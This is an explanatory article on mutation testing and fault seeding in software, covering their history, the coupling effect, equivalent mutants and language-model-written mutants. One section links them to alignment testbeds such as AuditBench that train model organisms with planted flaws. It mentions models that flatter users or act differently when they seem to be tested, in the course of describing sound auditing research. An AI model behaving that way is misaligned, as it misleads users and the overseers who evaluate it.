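# Mutation testing and fault seeding in software as precedents for planted-flaw tests of alignment techniques

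## What planting faults means and what it was invented to measure

Fault seeding is the practice of deliberately putting known defects into a computer program to see whether tests, tools or people can find them. Mutation testing automates this with a tool that makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the program's tests on every copy. Software engineers have done both since the 1970s. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, have recently done something similar. They train a language model to have a particular unwanted behaviour, then check whether a technique for inspecting models finds it or a technique for repairing models removes it.

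The procedure is roundabout because nobody has a list of a program's real faults, meaning the ones that arose during ordinary development. A test suite, the collection of tests that developers run against their code, is good if it detects those faults. When every test passes, the code may be sound or the tests may be weak, and developers can't tell which from the result. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field, counts not knowing when one has tested enough among the fundamental problems of software testing. Trying every input would settle the matter but can take too long. A function that takes just two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years.

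A planted fault avoids this problem because whoever planted it knows what and where it is, and can check whether the tests find it.

### A small function and three mutants

The lecture notes *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* show the idea on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
public int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
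    return b;
}
```

A mutation operator is a rule for making small changes to code, and a mutant is a copy of the program with one such change in it. The notes apply two operators to `min`. Swapping the comparison sign gives one mutant with `a > b` and another with `a <= b`. Deleting the `if` statement gives a mutant that always returns `b`. Here is what each version returns on four inputs, with wrong answers in bold:

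| Input (a, b) | Original | `a > b` | `if` deleted | `a <= b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | **2** | **2** | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 10 | 5 | **10** | **10** | 5 |

A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant survives if no test in the suite kills it. The test that expects 1 from `min(1, 2)` kills both the `a > b` mutant, which returns the larger number, and the deletion mutant, which always returns `b`. A test that expects 1 from `min(2, 1)` also kills the `a > b` mutant, but the deletion mutant passes it because `b` is now the right answer. If the suite contained only this second test, the programmer could learn from the surviving mutant that no test puts the smaller number first.

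No input kills the `a <= b` mutant. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score, which is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. A suite with only the test `min(1, 2)` therefore scores 2 out of 2. With only `min(2, 1)` it scores 1 out of 2, and with only `min(5, 5)` it scores 0.

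Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000* gives three conditions for killing a mutant, which explain why `min(5, 5)` does so badly. The test has to reach the changed statement, the change has to produce a wrong internal state, and that state has to affect the output. On the `a > b` mutant, `min(5, 5)` reaches the changed comparison, but 5 > 5 is false just as 5 < 5 is, so the internal state stays correct. On the `a <= b` mutant, the comparison comes out differently and the program takes the other branch, but both branches return 5, so the output is the same.

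The test also has to check the result. A test that called `min(1, 2)` and `min(2, 1)` and ignored the answers would achieve 100% line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, but it would kill no mutants.

The test `min(1, 2)` gets a perfect score by killing every killable mutant on the list, but it would still miss an obvious fault. If a programmer had mistakenly written a function that always returns `a`, it would return 1 on this input and pass. Replacing the condition with `true`, a change in the standard five-operator set that Papadakis and colleagues describe, would have exposed this gap. A mutation score measures a suite only against a particular collection of mutants, so it can miss weaknesses that other mutants would reveal.

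### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work with different aims began at about the same time. Gerald Weinberg's book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, from the start of the 1970s, suggested planting errors as a remedy for programmers' overconfidence. A programmer who knows that his program contains errors he didn't put there has a reason to keep looking. Weinberg took the idea from radar surveillance, where operators watched a screen for hours for very rare events, and the system fed them artificial ones to keep them alert and to measure their performance.

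*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a January 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits Harlan Mills of IBM with suggesting that programmers plant errors in a program to estimate how many it already contains. The planted errors serve the same purpose as marked fish in a method from wildlife biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist adds marked fish, takes a catch and looks at the mix of marked and unmarked fish in it.

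Mutation testing goes back to "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs", a term paper Richard Lipton wrote as a student at Carnegie Mellon in 1971. Lipton (2022), in *A Mutation Carol 2*, recounts that his professor, David Parnas, thought it either a bad idea or a reasonably clever one that didn't merit a PhD, depending on who tells the story. Little came of the paper for several years. Then Hamlet (1977), in *Testing Programs with the Aid of a Compiler*, proposed that programs carry their own tests, as lists of inputs and expected outputs for the compiler to check, and argued that some such lists exercise a program's structure as thoroughly as any tests could. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, made a claim the field has relied on ever since, which they named the coupling effect. Tests that uncover simple errors, they wrote, are in many cases also effective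 at uncovering much more complex ones.

It's worth seeing exactly how much the method needs from that claim, and Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, laid the logic out. Take a program P and a finite set of test inputs D. Let Φ be the set of programs "close" to P, the ones its author might have written instead by making different slips. P passes the mutant test if two things hold:

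- P gives the correct output on every input in D.
- Every program Q in Φ either behaves exactly like P on all inputs, or gives a different output from P on at least one input in D.

Now assume that a competent programmer wrote P, so that either P is correct or Φ contains a correct program Q. In the second case, P and Q are both right on the inputs in D, so they agree there. But the tests distinguish P from every program in Φ that behaves differently, so Q must behave exactly like P, and P is correct too.

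This proof draws a conclusion about all inputs from a finite set of tests, but it depends on the assumption about the programmer. Φ is also usually far too big to run, so testers run a small subset, typically the programs that differ from P by a single change. They trust that tests which eliminate this subset will also eliminate the rest of Φ. This second assumption, called the coupling effect, is empirical, and it might hold for some kinds of program and fail for others.

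Tim Budd's 1980 dissertation at Yale contained the first implementation, according to Lipton. The best-known early toolset, Mothra, followed in 1987 and applied 22 mutation operators to Fortran programs. Companies mostly ignored mutation testing. In 2000, Offutt and Untch gave three reasons: firms had little economic incentive to test so stringently, they had not managed to make unit testing (testing each small piece of a program separately) part of how they developed software, and the tools were not automated or economical enough. Mutation testing takes a lot of computation because the number of mutants grows roughly with the number of places where a program uses data multiplied by the number of data items it has, and every mutant needs at least one run.

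Researchers took up mutation testing more eagerly than industry did. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, gathered more than 390 papers from 1977 to 2009. Lipton (2023), in *Thanks to Rich*, a tribute to Richard DeMillo, cites a count of 87 mutation tools, for languages from C and Java to HTML. Industry has since adopted the technique, at least partly. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes mutation testing as widely used, though still hindered by the computing power it needs and the difficulty of fitting it into developers' routines. Some newer systems use language models to plant the faults. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes Meta's ACH, which uses one AI agent to generate faults relevant to a particular concern, another to remove equivalent mutants and another to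 write tests that catch the remaining faults.

### Grading, counting and comparing

People plant faults to measure three different things, and each measurement asks something different of the faults.

Mutation testing is mainly a way to grade a test suite. The score measures how demanding the tests are, a team can set a minimum for it, and the surviving mutants show where to add tests. Offutt and Untch point out that the process also tests the program itself thoroughly, because each test must first pass on the original, and a failure there means the tester has found an actual bug. The grade is meaningful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Offutt and Untch quote a premise from the researcher Robert Geist that if a program contains a fault, there will usually be some mutants that only a test that detects the fault can kill. The planted faults therefore don't need to resemble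 the real one, as long as killing them requires programmers to write a test that reveals it.

Mills planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained, which requires a much stronger assumption. If testers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they have probably found about three quarters of the real ones too, but only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find. The Air Force report acknowledged how little was known about this, and called its own starting assumption, that the process basically works, "rash". Any debugger will find some errors, while others seem to escape everyone. In practice, a debugger may be able to find only the easier bugs, and *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* notes that the estimate then covers only those. The program therefore looks cleaner than it is, and the count leaves out the faults that testing is worst at finding.

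The remaining use is comparing tools that look for bugs. An experimenter gives several tools the same planted faults and compares their recall (the share of the faults that each tool finds) and perhaps their false alarms (reported faults that don't exist). The tools may be test generators, source code analysers, or fuzzers, which run a program on very many generated inputs and watch for failures. This use has become very common in research. Of the 502 papers that Papadakis and colleagues collected for 2008 to 2017, 217 used mutants only to assess tests, more than in any other category.

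Comparing tools on planted faults only requires that the tools rank in the same order on real faults, even if the percentages differ. A tool that finds 60% of planted faults and 20% of real ones can still be better than one that finds 40% and 10%. But the ranking can be reversed if the planted faults happen to suit one tool's way of searching, and the scores alone wouldn't show this.

### The same move with language models

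Alignment researchers also lack a list of real flaws, and theirs is harder to draw up. Training produces a language model's behaviour and stores it across billions of numbers that no one can read the way a programmer reads code. A model might flatter its users, or behave differently when it appears to be under test, without anyone having intended it. An auditor is a person, program or AI agent that looks for such unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. If the auditor reports nothing, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something, the same ambiguity that a passing test suite leaves.

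So researchers plant flaws in models deliberately. A model organism is a language model trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. The name comes from biology, where scientists study mice or fruit flies in place of people. A planted-flaw testbed is a set of programs or models with known planted flaws, used to score the techniques that find or remove them. AuditBench is one made of language models. Because the researchers know what they trained in, they can mark an auditor's report right or wrong. Planting a flaw in a model is less precise than planting one in software. Changing `<` to `<=` alters one character, and anyone can read the result. Further training adjusts an enormous number of values at once, and it may make the behaviour weaker or broader than the researchers wanted, or leave other traces that an auditor could detect.

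In both fields, then, scores on planted flaws are useful only if they predict success on real ones. Software engineers can test when this holds. They keep records of bugs they have found and fixed, often with the code from just before and just after the repair, so an experimenter can run the same tests on mutants and on real faults and compare the results. Alignment researchers have far fewer documented cases to check against.

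## Choosing which faults to plant

There are four ways to create a planted fault. A tool can change the code by rule, a person can write a fault by hand, an engineer can reintroduce an old bug, or a language model can write a new one. Rule-made faults are by far the easiest to produce, but they look least like programmers' own mistakes. Mutation testing depends on an argument that this difference doesn't matter much.

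### Mutation operators

A mutation tool reads through a program, finds every place where one of its operators applies and writes a separate mutant for each possible change. Papadakis and colleagues list five operators that researchers usually treat as the minimum:

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value insertion | Replaces a value with zero, its absolute value or the negative of that | `x` becomes `abs(x)` |
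| Arithmetic replacement | Swaps one arithmetic sign for another, or keeps only one side | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Logical replacement | Swaps "and" for "or", keeps one side, or fixes the result | `a && b` becomes `false` |
| Relational replacement | Swaps one comparison for another, or fixes the result | `a < b` becomes `a <= b` |
| Unary insertion | Negates a condition or a number, or adds or subtracts one | `done` becomes `!done` |

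Budd and colleagues tested Fortran programs with 23 mutation operators. One of these changed the meaning of a loop without changing the program's text, so the mutant might skip a loop body that the original would have run. They also checked for gaps in their set with a "beat the system" experiment, in which a highly skilled person tried to get errors past the tool. If the expert consistently succeeded with one type of error, the tool might need a new operator for that type.

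Running mutants takes far more computing time than generating them, and much of that time goes to mutants that are of little use to a tester. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, on the 164 short functions of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It produced 2,841 mutants, of which 1,063 wouldn't run or ran out of time, and 1,473 failed the tests that come with each function, about eight on average. Only 305 passed those tests.

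The great advantage of mutation operators is that nobody picks the faults. Anyone who runs the same tool with the same settings on the same code gets the same mutants, so it's hard to bias the result, even by accident. But operators don't take into account what the program is for. An operator can turn `price < limit` into `price <= limit`, but it can't base a fault on a misunderstanding of what the customer asked for.

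### Why small changes might be enough

Two hypotheses justify testing with such small faults. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that a competent programmer's program is close to a correct one. The proof by Budd and colleagues assumes this, and there is some evidence for it. *The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, cites an estimate that 90% of faults involve fewer than ten tokens, where a token is a single name, number or symbol. That is small, but a typical mutant changes only one token, so even a competent programmer's mistakes will often be bigger than anything on the tool's list.

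The coupling effect is supposed to make simple planted faults sufficient. *Mutation Testing Theory*, an online introduction to the field, quotes the original claim by DeMillo and colleagues that test data that exposes every simple error is "so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors".

Budd and colleagues give an example of how killing a mutant can expose a fault that looks nothing like it. A Fortran routine sorts data into groups and counts the values in each. Because of a planted error, it reads the number of groups from the wrong place in an array and gets the upper limit of the data instead. One mutant, in a different part of the routine, replaces a variable with the constant 1. The variable always equals the upper limit at that point, and to kill the mutant a tester needs a data value above the upper limit but below 1, so the upper limit must also be below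 1. The planted error copies this limit into the number of groups, which has to be a whole number and so becomes zero or less. The routine then tries to update group zero, which doesn't exist, and this reveals the error to the tester.

Jeff Offutt made the coupling effect measurable by splitting it into two versions. In the general version, tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones. In the narrower version, tests that kill all the simple mutants, which have one change each, should kill most of the complex mutants, which have more than one.

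He tested the narrower version in experiments that he published in 1992. The procedure is to collect tests that kill the single-change mutants, combine the changes in twos and threes, and run the same tests on the combinations. By Gopinath and colleagues' account, the tests killed up to 99% of all the mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample of those with three. (Sampling is hard to avoid. A program with 1,000 simple mutants has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.)

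Theorists have tried to explain why the figure is so high. Budd and colleagues found a proof for decision tables, which are programs made up of rules such as "if the first condition holds and the second doesn't, do this". A rule can also ignore a condition, and each of their mutants changes one such "don't care" entry to a yes or a no. They proved that tests which kill all these mutants distinguish the program from every other table with the same conditions and actions, however much its rules differ. The proof requires each rule to have a distinct set of actions. They also found two tables that don't meet this requirement and for which the claim fails. Eight of the 16 possible inputs kill every mutant of the first table, and the second table agrees with it on all eight, but the two tables differ on another input.

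Gopinath and colleagues make a more general argument about masking, where one fault hides another. They consider a program that passes its input through two functions in turn, each containing a fault, and ask whether a test that exposes the first fault when it is the only fault will still expose it when both are present.

If the second function can receive *m* different values and return *n*, there are *n*^*m* possible functions of this type. To hide the first fault, the faulty second function has to turn the wrong intermediate value into the right final answer. This determines one of its *m* outputs and leaves the others free, so *n*^(*m*−1) of the possible functions, or one in *n*, would hide the fault. The test therefore catches the fault with probability 1 − 1/*n*. If the function returns a 32-bit integer, the chance that the fault is hidden is about one in four billion. If it returns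 only true or false, the chance is one in two, so a single test gives much less protection.

The calculation treats every possible faulty function as equally likely, which is wrong. A programmer who makes a mistake in a sorting routine is far more likely to write a slightly broken sort than a random shuffle. Gopinath and colleagues think this makes masking even rarer than calculated, because a slightly broken function usually gives the same output as the original and so passes the first error along. They couldn't put probabilities on this, so they looked for evidence in real code. They reversed past changes to 25 open-source projects to create faults, then combined the faults into 1,126 pairs. More than 99% of the tests that had caught the separate faults also caught the pair.

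The theory doesn't cover some pairs of faults. The Python line `x, y = y, x` swaps two values. Changing either letter on the right-hand side makes both values the same, and changing both leaves the values unswapped. This combined effect doesn't follow from what the two changes do separately. Gopinath and colleagues count the combination as a simple fault in its own right, so nobody can be sure of having listed all the simple faults.

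### What a pair of mutants leaves out

All this evidence is weaker than it looks. Offutt built his complex faults by combining simple mutants, and he used tests chosen to kill each of those mutants individually. A combination could escape only if its changes cancelled each other out on every test, and the 99% figure means this rarely happens. The experiment with reversed changes is closer to ordinary development, but it also starts with faults that the tests catch individually.

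A real complex fault needn't contain any simple mutants. Suppose a programmer writes a shop's discount-code program and forgets that the codes expire. The repair is several new lines that compare two dates. The faulty program has no dates for a mutation operator to change, so killing its mutants doesn't require testing an expired code. A test suite could kill every mutant and still miss the fault. It might also catch the fault by luck, as the Fortran tester did, but no theorem guarantees this.

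So Offutt's results support the coupling effect for mutants, but the broader claim about faults in general has to be checked against real faults. *Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing* points out that if the broader claim were false for real systems, mutation testing would not be a reliable way to decide whether a program has been tested enough. None of these experiments bears on flaws that researchers train into language models.

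### Hand-written faults and old bugs

A person can easily plant the discount fault by deleting the date check from a correct program. Writing a fault by hand means reading the code, thinking of a plausible mistake, editing the program and confirming that it still runs but now gives a wrong answer. This takes time, so collections of handmade faults tend to be small. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, note that two of the best-known sets of broken programs, QuixBugs and HumanEvalFix, have 40 and 164 programs. The faults are also tiny, with a single line each in QuixBugs and an average of 1.1 changed lines in HumanEvalFix.

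Hand-written faults reflect whoever wrote them. A tool's score could double or halve depending on whether that person plants careless slips or traps. Without a rule for choosing the faults, another laboratory can't produce a second set of the same kind to check the score.

Old bugs avoid this, because a programmer made each one by mistake. Gopinath and colleagues' method is one way to put them back. For each change in a project's history, they generated a patch that undid it, then applied the patch to the latest version of the code, leaving the latest tests in place. They kept only the patches that compiled and then made at least one test fail. Across the 25 projects, 5,208 patches compiled, and 510 of those caused a failure. Some of the 510 may not be old bugs, since undoing the addition of a feature also makes tests fail.

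Other researchers have compiled sets of confirmed bugs. Defects4J began in 2014 with 357 bugs from five Java programs, and BugsInPy has 493 from 17 Python projects. These are about as realistic as planted faults can be, but the sets include only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. They are also public, so a language model's training data may include the fixes.

### Mutants written by language models

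A language model can in principle plant faults as easily as a rule can, but with a person's grasp of what the code is meant to do. Giving it a correct program and asking for a bug works badly, though. Szalontai and colleagues tried this, mostly with small open models, and the bugs were often too easy to spot. Larger models have also produced obvious bugs. Of the 1,414 Python programs in DebugBench, a set of broken programs made with GPT-4, 832 have such basic errors that Python can't parse them. Some of the others contain comments such as "Here is the bug".

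Szalontai and colleagues got better results by training a model on human mistakes. They paired programmers' rejected submissions to coding problems with similar accepted ones by the same person. They then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 10,310 such pairs to turn correct code into faulty code. An earlier version often returned the program unchanged, so they had the model write a diff instead, a listing of the code that marks the lines to remove and add. They asked for ten faulty versions of each of 3,438 programs. After they removed duplicates, unparsable code, versions that differed too much from the original and versions that passed every test, 12,629 remained, or 37%. The last filter removes equivalent mutants, but also any real fault too subtle for the tests to catch.

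Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, compared three systems on 1,991 real Java bugs. Each system mutated the repaired code, and they checked how close the mutants came to the original bug. LLMorpheus uses only a prompt. LLMut adds a fixed set of real bugs to the prompt as examples. Their own system, SMART, takes its examples from 130,000 past bug fixes, choosing the six most similar to the code in question. It also processes each function in separate chunks, and they fine-tuned its models on 13,760 mutants that tests for real bugs had killed. In one case, SMART retrieved an old bug in which someone had confused rows with columns, and made a similar fault by changing `getRowCount()` to `getColumnCount()`, which no standard mutation operator would do.

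To measure closeness, they compared the tests that fail on the mutant with the tests that fail on the real bug. The score is the number of tests in both groups, divided by the square root of the product of the two group sizes. If the bug fails one test and the mutant fails that test and three others, the score is 1/√(1 × 4), or 50%. These are the results on 701 bugs from Defects4J:

| | LLMorpheus (GPT-4o) | LLMut (Qwen-2.5-32B) | SMART (Qwen-2.5-32B) |
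|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants produced | 4,092 | 23,708 | 23,083 |
| Share that compile | 58.7% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| Share that are not duplicates | 88.3% | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| Share killed by a test that reveals the real bug | 48.6% | 37.3% | 42.8% |
| Share of bug-revealing tests that kill some mutant | 51.4% | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| Average closeness to the real bug | 16.1% | 25.3% | 29.2% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both systems used the same model and produced about the same number of mutants. SMART did better on every measure, but average closeness rose by only four points and was still below 30%. Its clearest gain was that it covered more of the bugs. LLMorpheus made far fewer mutants, but a larger share of them were killed by a test that reveals the real bug. Wang and colleagues call these mutants coupled, but they use the word loosely, since other tests might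 kill the same mutant and miss the bug.

On the other 1,290 bugs, which come from short programs written for contests, all three systems produced code that compiles more often. SMART's closeness score with the same model rose to 49.6%, compared with 43.0% for LLMut. Results from small, self-contained programs therefore probably overstate how well these methods work. The prompt also limits SMART to changing one line at a time, while the Defects4J bugs affect two functions on average.

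The table omits equivalent mutants because Wang and colleagues assumed they were rare and didn't count them. Kiele and colleagues did look for them, in an experiment with a different aim. They showed a model a function and its existing tests and asked for a realistic bug that would pass all the tests but fail on other valid inputs. They then ran the altered function on a much larger set of tests the model hadn't seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 of the 164 HumanEval functions, or 88%, but on only 20 when it couldn't see the existing tests. Only 4% of mutmut's mutants met the same standard. Weaker models did worse. Qwen3-32B, for example, succeeded on 68 functions, and another 46 of its mutants failed to run or timed out.

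On HumanEval and a second set of 378 problems, 65 of Gemini's 542 mutants passed even the larger set of tests. One of the researchers checked these by hand and judged that 9 were equivalent to the original, 49 were real faults that those tests had missed, and 7 depended on cases that the problem description left unclear. Equivalent mutants therefore made up under 2% of the total, although this figure relies on one person's judgement and covers only short functions.

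The difference between the 88% and 4% success rates is mostly because the model's faults were meant to get past the tests and mutmut's weren't. It doesn't show that the model's faults are more like programmers' mistakes. Judging by how many of the hidden tests caught them, the model's faults weren't clearly harder to detect than mutmut's either.

How efficient a method looks depends on what one measures. SMART sends a model 4.6 requests per function where LLMut sends one, and uses about six times as many tokens. Fine-tuning took between four and 21 hours, depending on model size. But Kiele and colleagues found that a model can take less time per useful fault than a rule-based tool. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini needed 37 seconds for each fault that got past the existing tests and failed a hidden one, while mutmut needed 54 because almost none of its mutants did both.

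### Which source for which purpose

Mutation operators are the place to start when grading a test suite, because they take little effort to apply, are repeatable, and produce the same mutants whichever suite is being graded. Mutants that a model writes with access to the suite are unsuitable for grading, because the model designs them to survive its tests, and even an excellent suite would score close to zero. They are the best choice for a team deciding which tests to write next.

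Estimating how many faults remain requires planted faults that are as hard to find as the real ones, so mutation operators are a poor source. A few basic tests caught about five in six of the mutmut mutants that ran on HumanEval. Old bugs from the same project are the best available source, though they are also biased towards bugs people have managed to find.

Old bugs are the first choice for comparing bug-finding tools, and model-written faults can be added when there aren't enough of them. Comparing fuzzers takes so many faults that researchers have built programs to inject them. It helps to use at least two sources, check that the tools rank in the same order on each, and leave out any source that was used to build one of the tools. Hand-written faults are worth the effort when the question is about one particular danger, such as a program that reveals private data, and someone who understands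 that danger can write them.

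## Checking that each planted fault is present and distinct

Some planted faults, whatever their source, do not change what the program does. A tester who leaves in these equivalent mutants, such as the `a <= b` version of `min`, can never reach a score of 100%. Other planted faults do break the program but duplicate one another, so one weakness in the tests counts several times. The experimenter has to check for both problems before calculating a score.

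### Equivalent mutants

No method can tell for every program whether a mutation changes its behavior, as Tim Budd and Dana Angluin pointed out in a 1982 paper on the theory of testing, though a programmer can see at a glance that `a <= b` changes nothing in a four-line function. The usual argument is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether any two programs behave the same. For any program H, we could write a small program that runs H and then returns 0, and a mutant that returns 1 instead. The two give different answers if H eventually stops, but they are equivalent if H runs forever, because then neither returns anything. The checker would therefore also determine whether H ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every H.

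Checkers can still settle many ordinary cases and leave the rest undecided. How much the undecided cases matter depends on how common equivalent mutants are, and estimates vary widely. Kiele and colleagues cite a range of 5% to 20% of all mutants, while *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* cites 4% to 39%. The share is much higher among mutants that survive the tests. David Schuler and Andreas Zeller classified 140 mutants from seven Java programs by hand for a 2010 paper, and about 45% of the survivors were equivalent. Each mutant took them about 15 minutes to classify.

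These figures are compatible, because tests can kill other mutants but not equivalent ones. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 mutants, 100 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 800. Equivalent mutants are 10% of the total but half of the 200 survivors. Checking the survivors at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, and excluding the equivalent ones would raise the score from 80% to 89%.

A team can skip a puzzling survivor if it only wants ideas for new tests, but not if it wants an accurate score. According to *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, recent reports from industry don't treat equivalent mutants as the main obstacle to using mutation testing. This may be because the teams involved only want ideas for new tests.

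### Ways to detect them

The simplest way to show that a mutant isn't equivalent to the original program is to run more tests, since a mutant that fails a test the original passes must behave differently. Kiele and colleagues used test suites 80 and 35 times larger than the original suites. Someone still has to look at the mutants that pass every test.

Trivial compiler equivalence instead proves that some mutants are equivalent to the original. The tester compiles the original and the mutant with the same compiler and compares the resulting machine code. If the two files are identical, the programs must behave identically. Suppose a mutation operator changes the last line of `min` from `return b` to `return b++`, which returns the old value of `b` and adds one to the variable. The function ends there, so nothing uses the larger value. An optimising compiler deletes the addition and produces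 the same machine code as for the original. A compiler that does little optimising will keep it, so the comparison misses the equivalence. Java's standard compiler, for example, translates `<` and `<=` into different instructions, so comparing its output wouldn't show that the `a <= b` mutant is equivalent.

Constraint-based methods can prove that a mutant is equivalent to the original program. They express the conditions for killing the mutant as equations and inequalities, then use a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. To kill the `a <= b` mutant, an input needs `a` equal to `b` for the comparisons to differ, and `a` not equal to `b` for the outputs to differ. No input meets both conditions, so the solver proves the mutant equivalent without running the program. In a longer program, the conditions have to cover every route from the changed line to the output. A loop can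 create an unlimited number of routes, and a tool that stops after the first few hasn't proved anything about the others.

A language model can give an answer on whether any mutant is equivalent to the original code, but the answer is only a guess. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* tested 13 models and model families on pairs of original and mutated functions, 3,302 in Java and 1,088 in C. Some models turned each function into a list of numbers, which a small classifier used to label the pair "equivalent" or "not equivalent". Fine-tuning trained the model and the classifier together on half of the pairs. The study also asked some models directly for a yes or a no.

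They scored each method with F1, which combines precision (how often an answer is right when the method gives it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve that answer get it). They calculated F1 separately for "equivalent" and "not equivalent" and took the average. The first row of the table shows what a program would score by always giving the more common answer:

| Method | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
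| Always the more common answer | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Comparing compiled code, best version | 10.1% | 50.8% |
| Best older machine-learning classifier | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| Best language model with prompting only | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 85.6% |
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 86.6% |

The averages don't show how many genuine faults each model mislabelled as equivalent mutants, but the counts can be worked out from the precision, recall and size of each test set. In Java, UniXCoder found 160 of the 249 equivalent mutants and mislabelled 9 of the other 1,401 as equivalent. In C, CodeT5+ found 438 of 453 but mislabelled 11 of the 91 mutants that did change the program. When grading tests, mislabelling a genuine fault is more harmful than missing an equivalent mutant, because it removes the fault from the list and hides any gap in the tests that the fault would have exposed.

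The low score for compiled code in C mostly reflects how the researchers ran the comparison. Some functions wouldn't compile with their compiler versions, and they marked each affected pair as a wrong answer. The arithmetic implies the method got credit for none of the 453 equivalent pairs. It was also marked wrong on 30 of the 91 non-equivalent pairs, which is hard to explain except by failed compilation, because programs that behave differently can't have the same machine code.

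The fine-tuned models probably did better here than they would on a new project. The researchers split the pairs at random, so the training and test halves contain mutants of the same 19 Java and 18 C programs. The prompting results are out of date because the GPT-4 version tested is from 2023. It recognised only about one in twenty of the equivalent C pairs when given no examples, and newer models may do much better.

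Comparing compiled code and using solvers can remove some equivalent mutants with certainty, and extra tests can confirm that some of the others are real faults. A classifier is most useful after that, for ordering the remaining mutants so that a person checks the most likely cases first.

### Duplicate and subsumed mutants

Two mutants are duplicates if they behave like each other but differently from the original. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one test kills A and every test that kills A also kills B. Papadakis and colleagues call both duplicates and subsumed mutants redundant.

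The `min` function is enough to show how this works. Here are four of its mutants, each of which breaks the function, with the four inputs used earlier:

| Test | `a > b` | `if` deleted | Condition set to `false` | Condition set to `true` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `min(1, 2)` | killed | killed | killed | survives |
| `min(2, 1)` | killed | survives | survives | killed |
| `min(5, 5)` | survives | survives | survives | survives |
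| `min(5, 10)` | killed | killed | killed | survives |

Deleting the `if` and setting its condition to `false` both produce a function that always returns `b`, so these mutants are duplicates and a tester can drop either one. The deletion mutant subsumes `a > b` because the tests that kill it, `min(1, 2)` and `min(5, 10)`, also kill `a > b`. The mutant with the condition set to `true` also subsumes `a > b`, since `min(2, 1)` kills both.

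That leaves two informative mutants. A suite needs a test with the smaller number first to kill the deletion mutant, and a test with the larger number first to kill the `true` mutant. A suite that kills both also kills the other two mutants, so keeping those two inflates the score without changing which tests a programmer has to write.

Here the relationships hold for every possible input. A test kills the deletion mutant when `a` is smaller than `b`, the `true` mutant when `a` is larger, and the `a > b` mutant whenever the two numbers differ. For most programs, a tester can only infer the relationships from the available tests, and one more test can overturn them. If `min(2, 1)` were the only test, the `a > b` and `true` mutants would look like duplicates, but adding `min(1, 2)` would show that they differ.

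Papadakis and colleagues note that finding all the redundant mutants is also undecidable. But a tester who has already compiled every mutant to compare it with the original can remove some duplicates with almost no extra computation, by grouping mutants with identical machine code and keeping one from each group.

### When the same program gives different results

Killing a mutant is straightforward when `min(1, 2)` returns the same number every time. But two neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds will usually score slightly differently. If a mutated network scores one point below the original, the difference may be due to the mutation or to chance.

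Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, where they planted faults in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One of their 52 mutation operators sets some of the network's internal values to zero, and another lets a network that should predict the next word see upcoming words.

They first checked that each fault was present in the network. If an operator was meant to change particular stored values, a program confirmed that those values had changed by the right amount and that no others had. This check shows that the network had been altered, but the alteration may have no effect on its output.

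They then trained a clean and a faulty version of the network five times each, using the same random seed for both versions in each pair so that differences in seed would not affect the comparison. They measured the accuracy of networks that classify text, and how well networks that generate text predicted the next word.

If the fault has no effect, each of the five differences in the significance test is equally likely to favour the faulty network or the clean one. The differences can have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and the faulty network does worse every time in only one of them. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/32, about 3%, which is below the 5% limit that Jahan and colleagues set. If even one pair goes the other way, the probability is at least 2/32, about 6%, and the mutant survives. Four pairs would be too few, because even if the faulty network did worse in all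 four, the probability would be 1/16, also about 6%.

This test doesn't measure how large the effect is. A tiny drop in all five pairs counts as a kill, while four large drops and one small gain don't. DeepCrime, an earlier tool for mutating neural networks, also requires a minimum effect size.

Jahan and colleagues killed 1,598 of 1,955 mutants (82%) in the networks that classify text, but only 1,180 of 2,141 (55%) in those that generate it. They discarded the survivors because they couldn't be sure that these contained a working fault. To guard against false kills, they also ran the test on pairs of clean networks that differed only in their random seeds.

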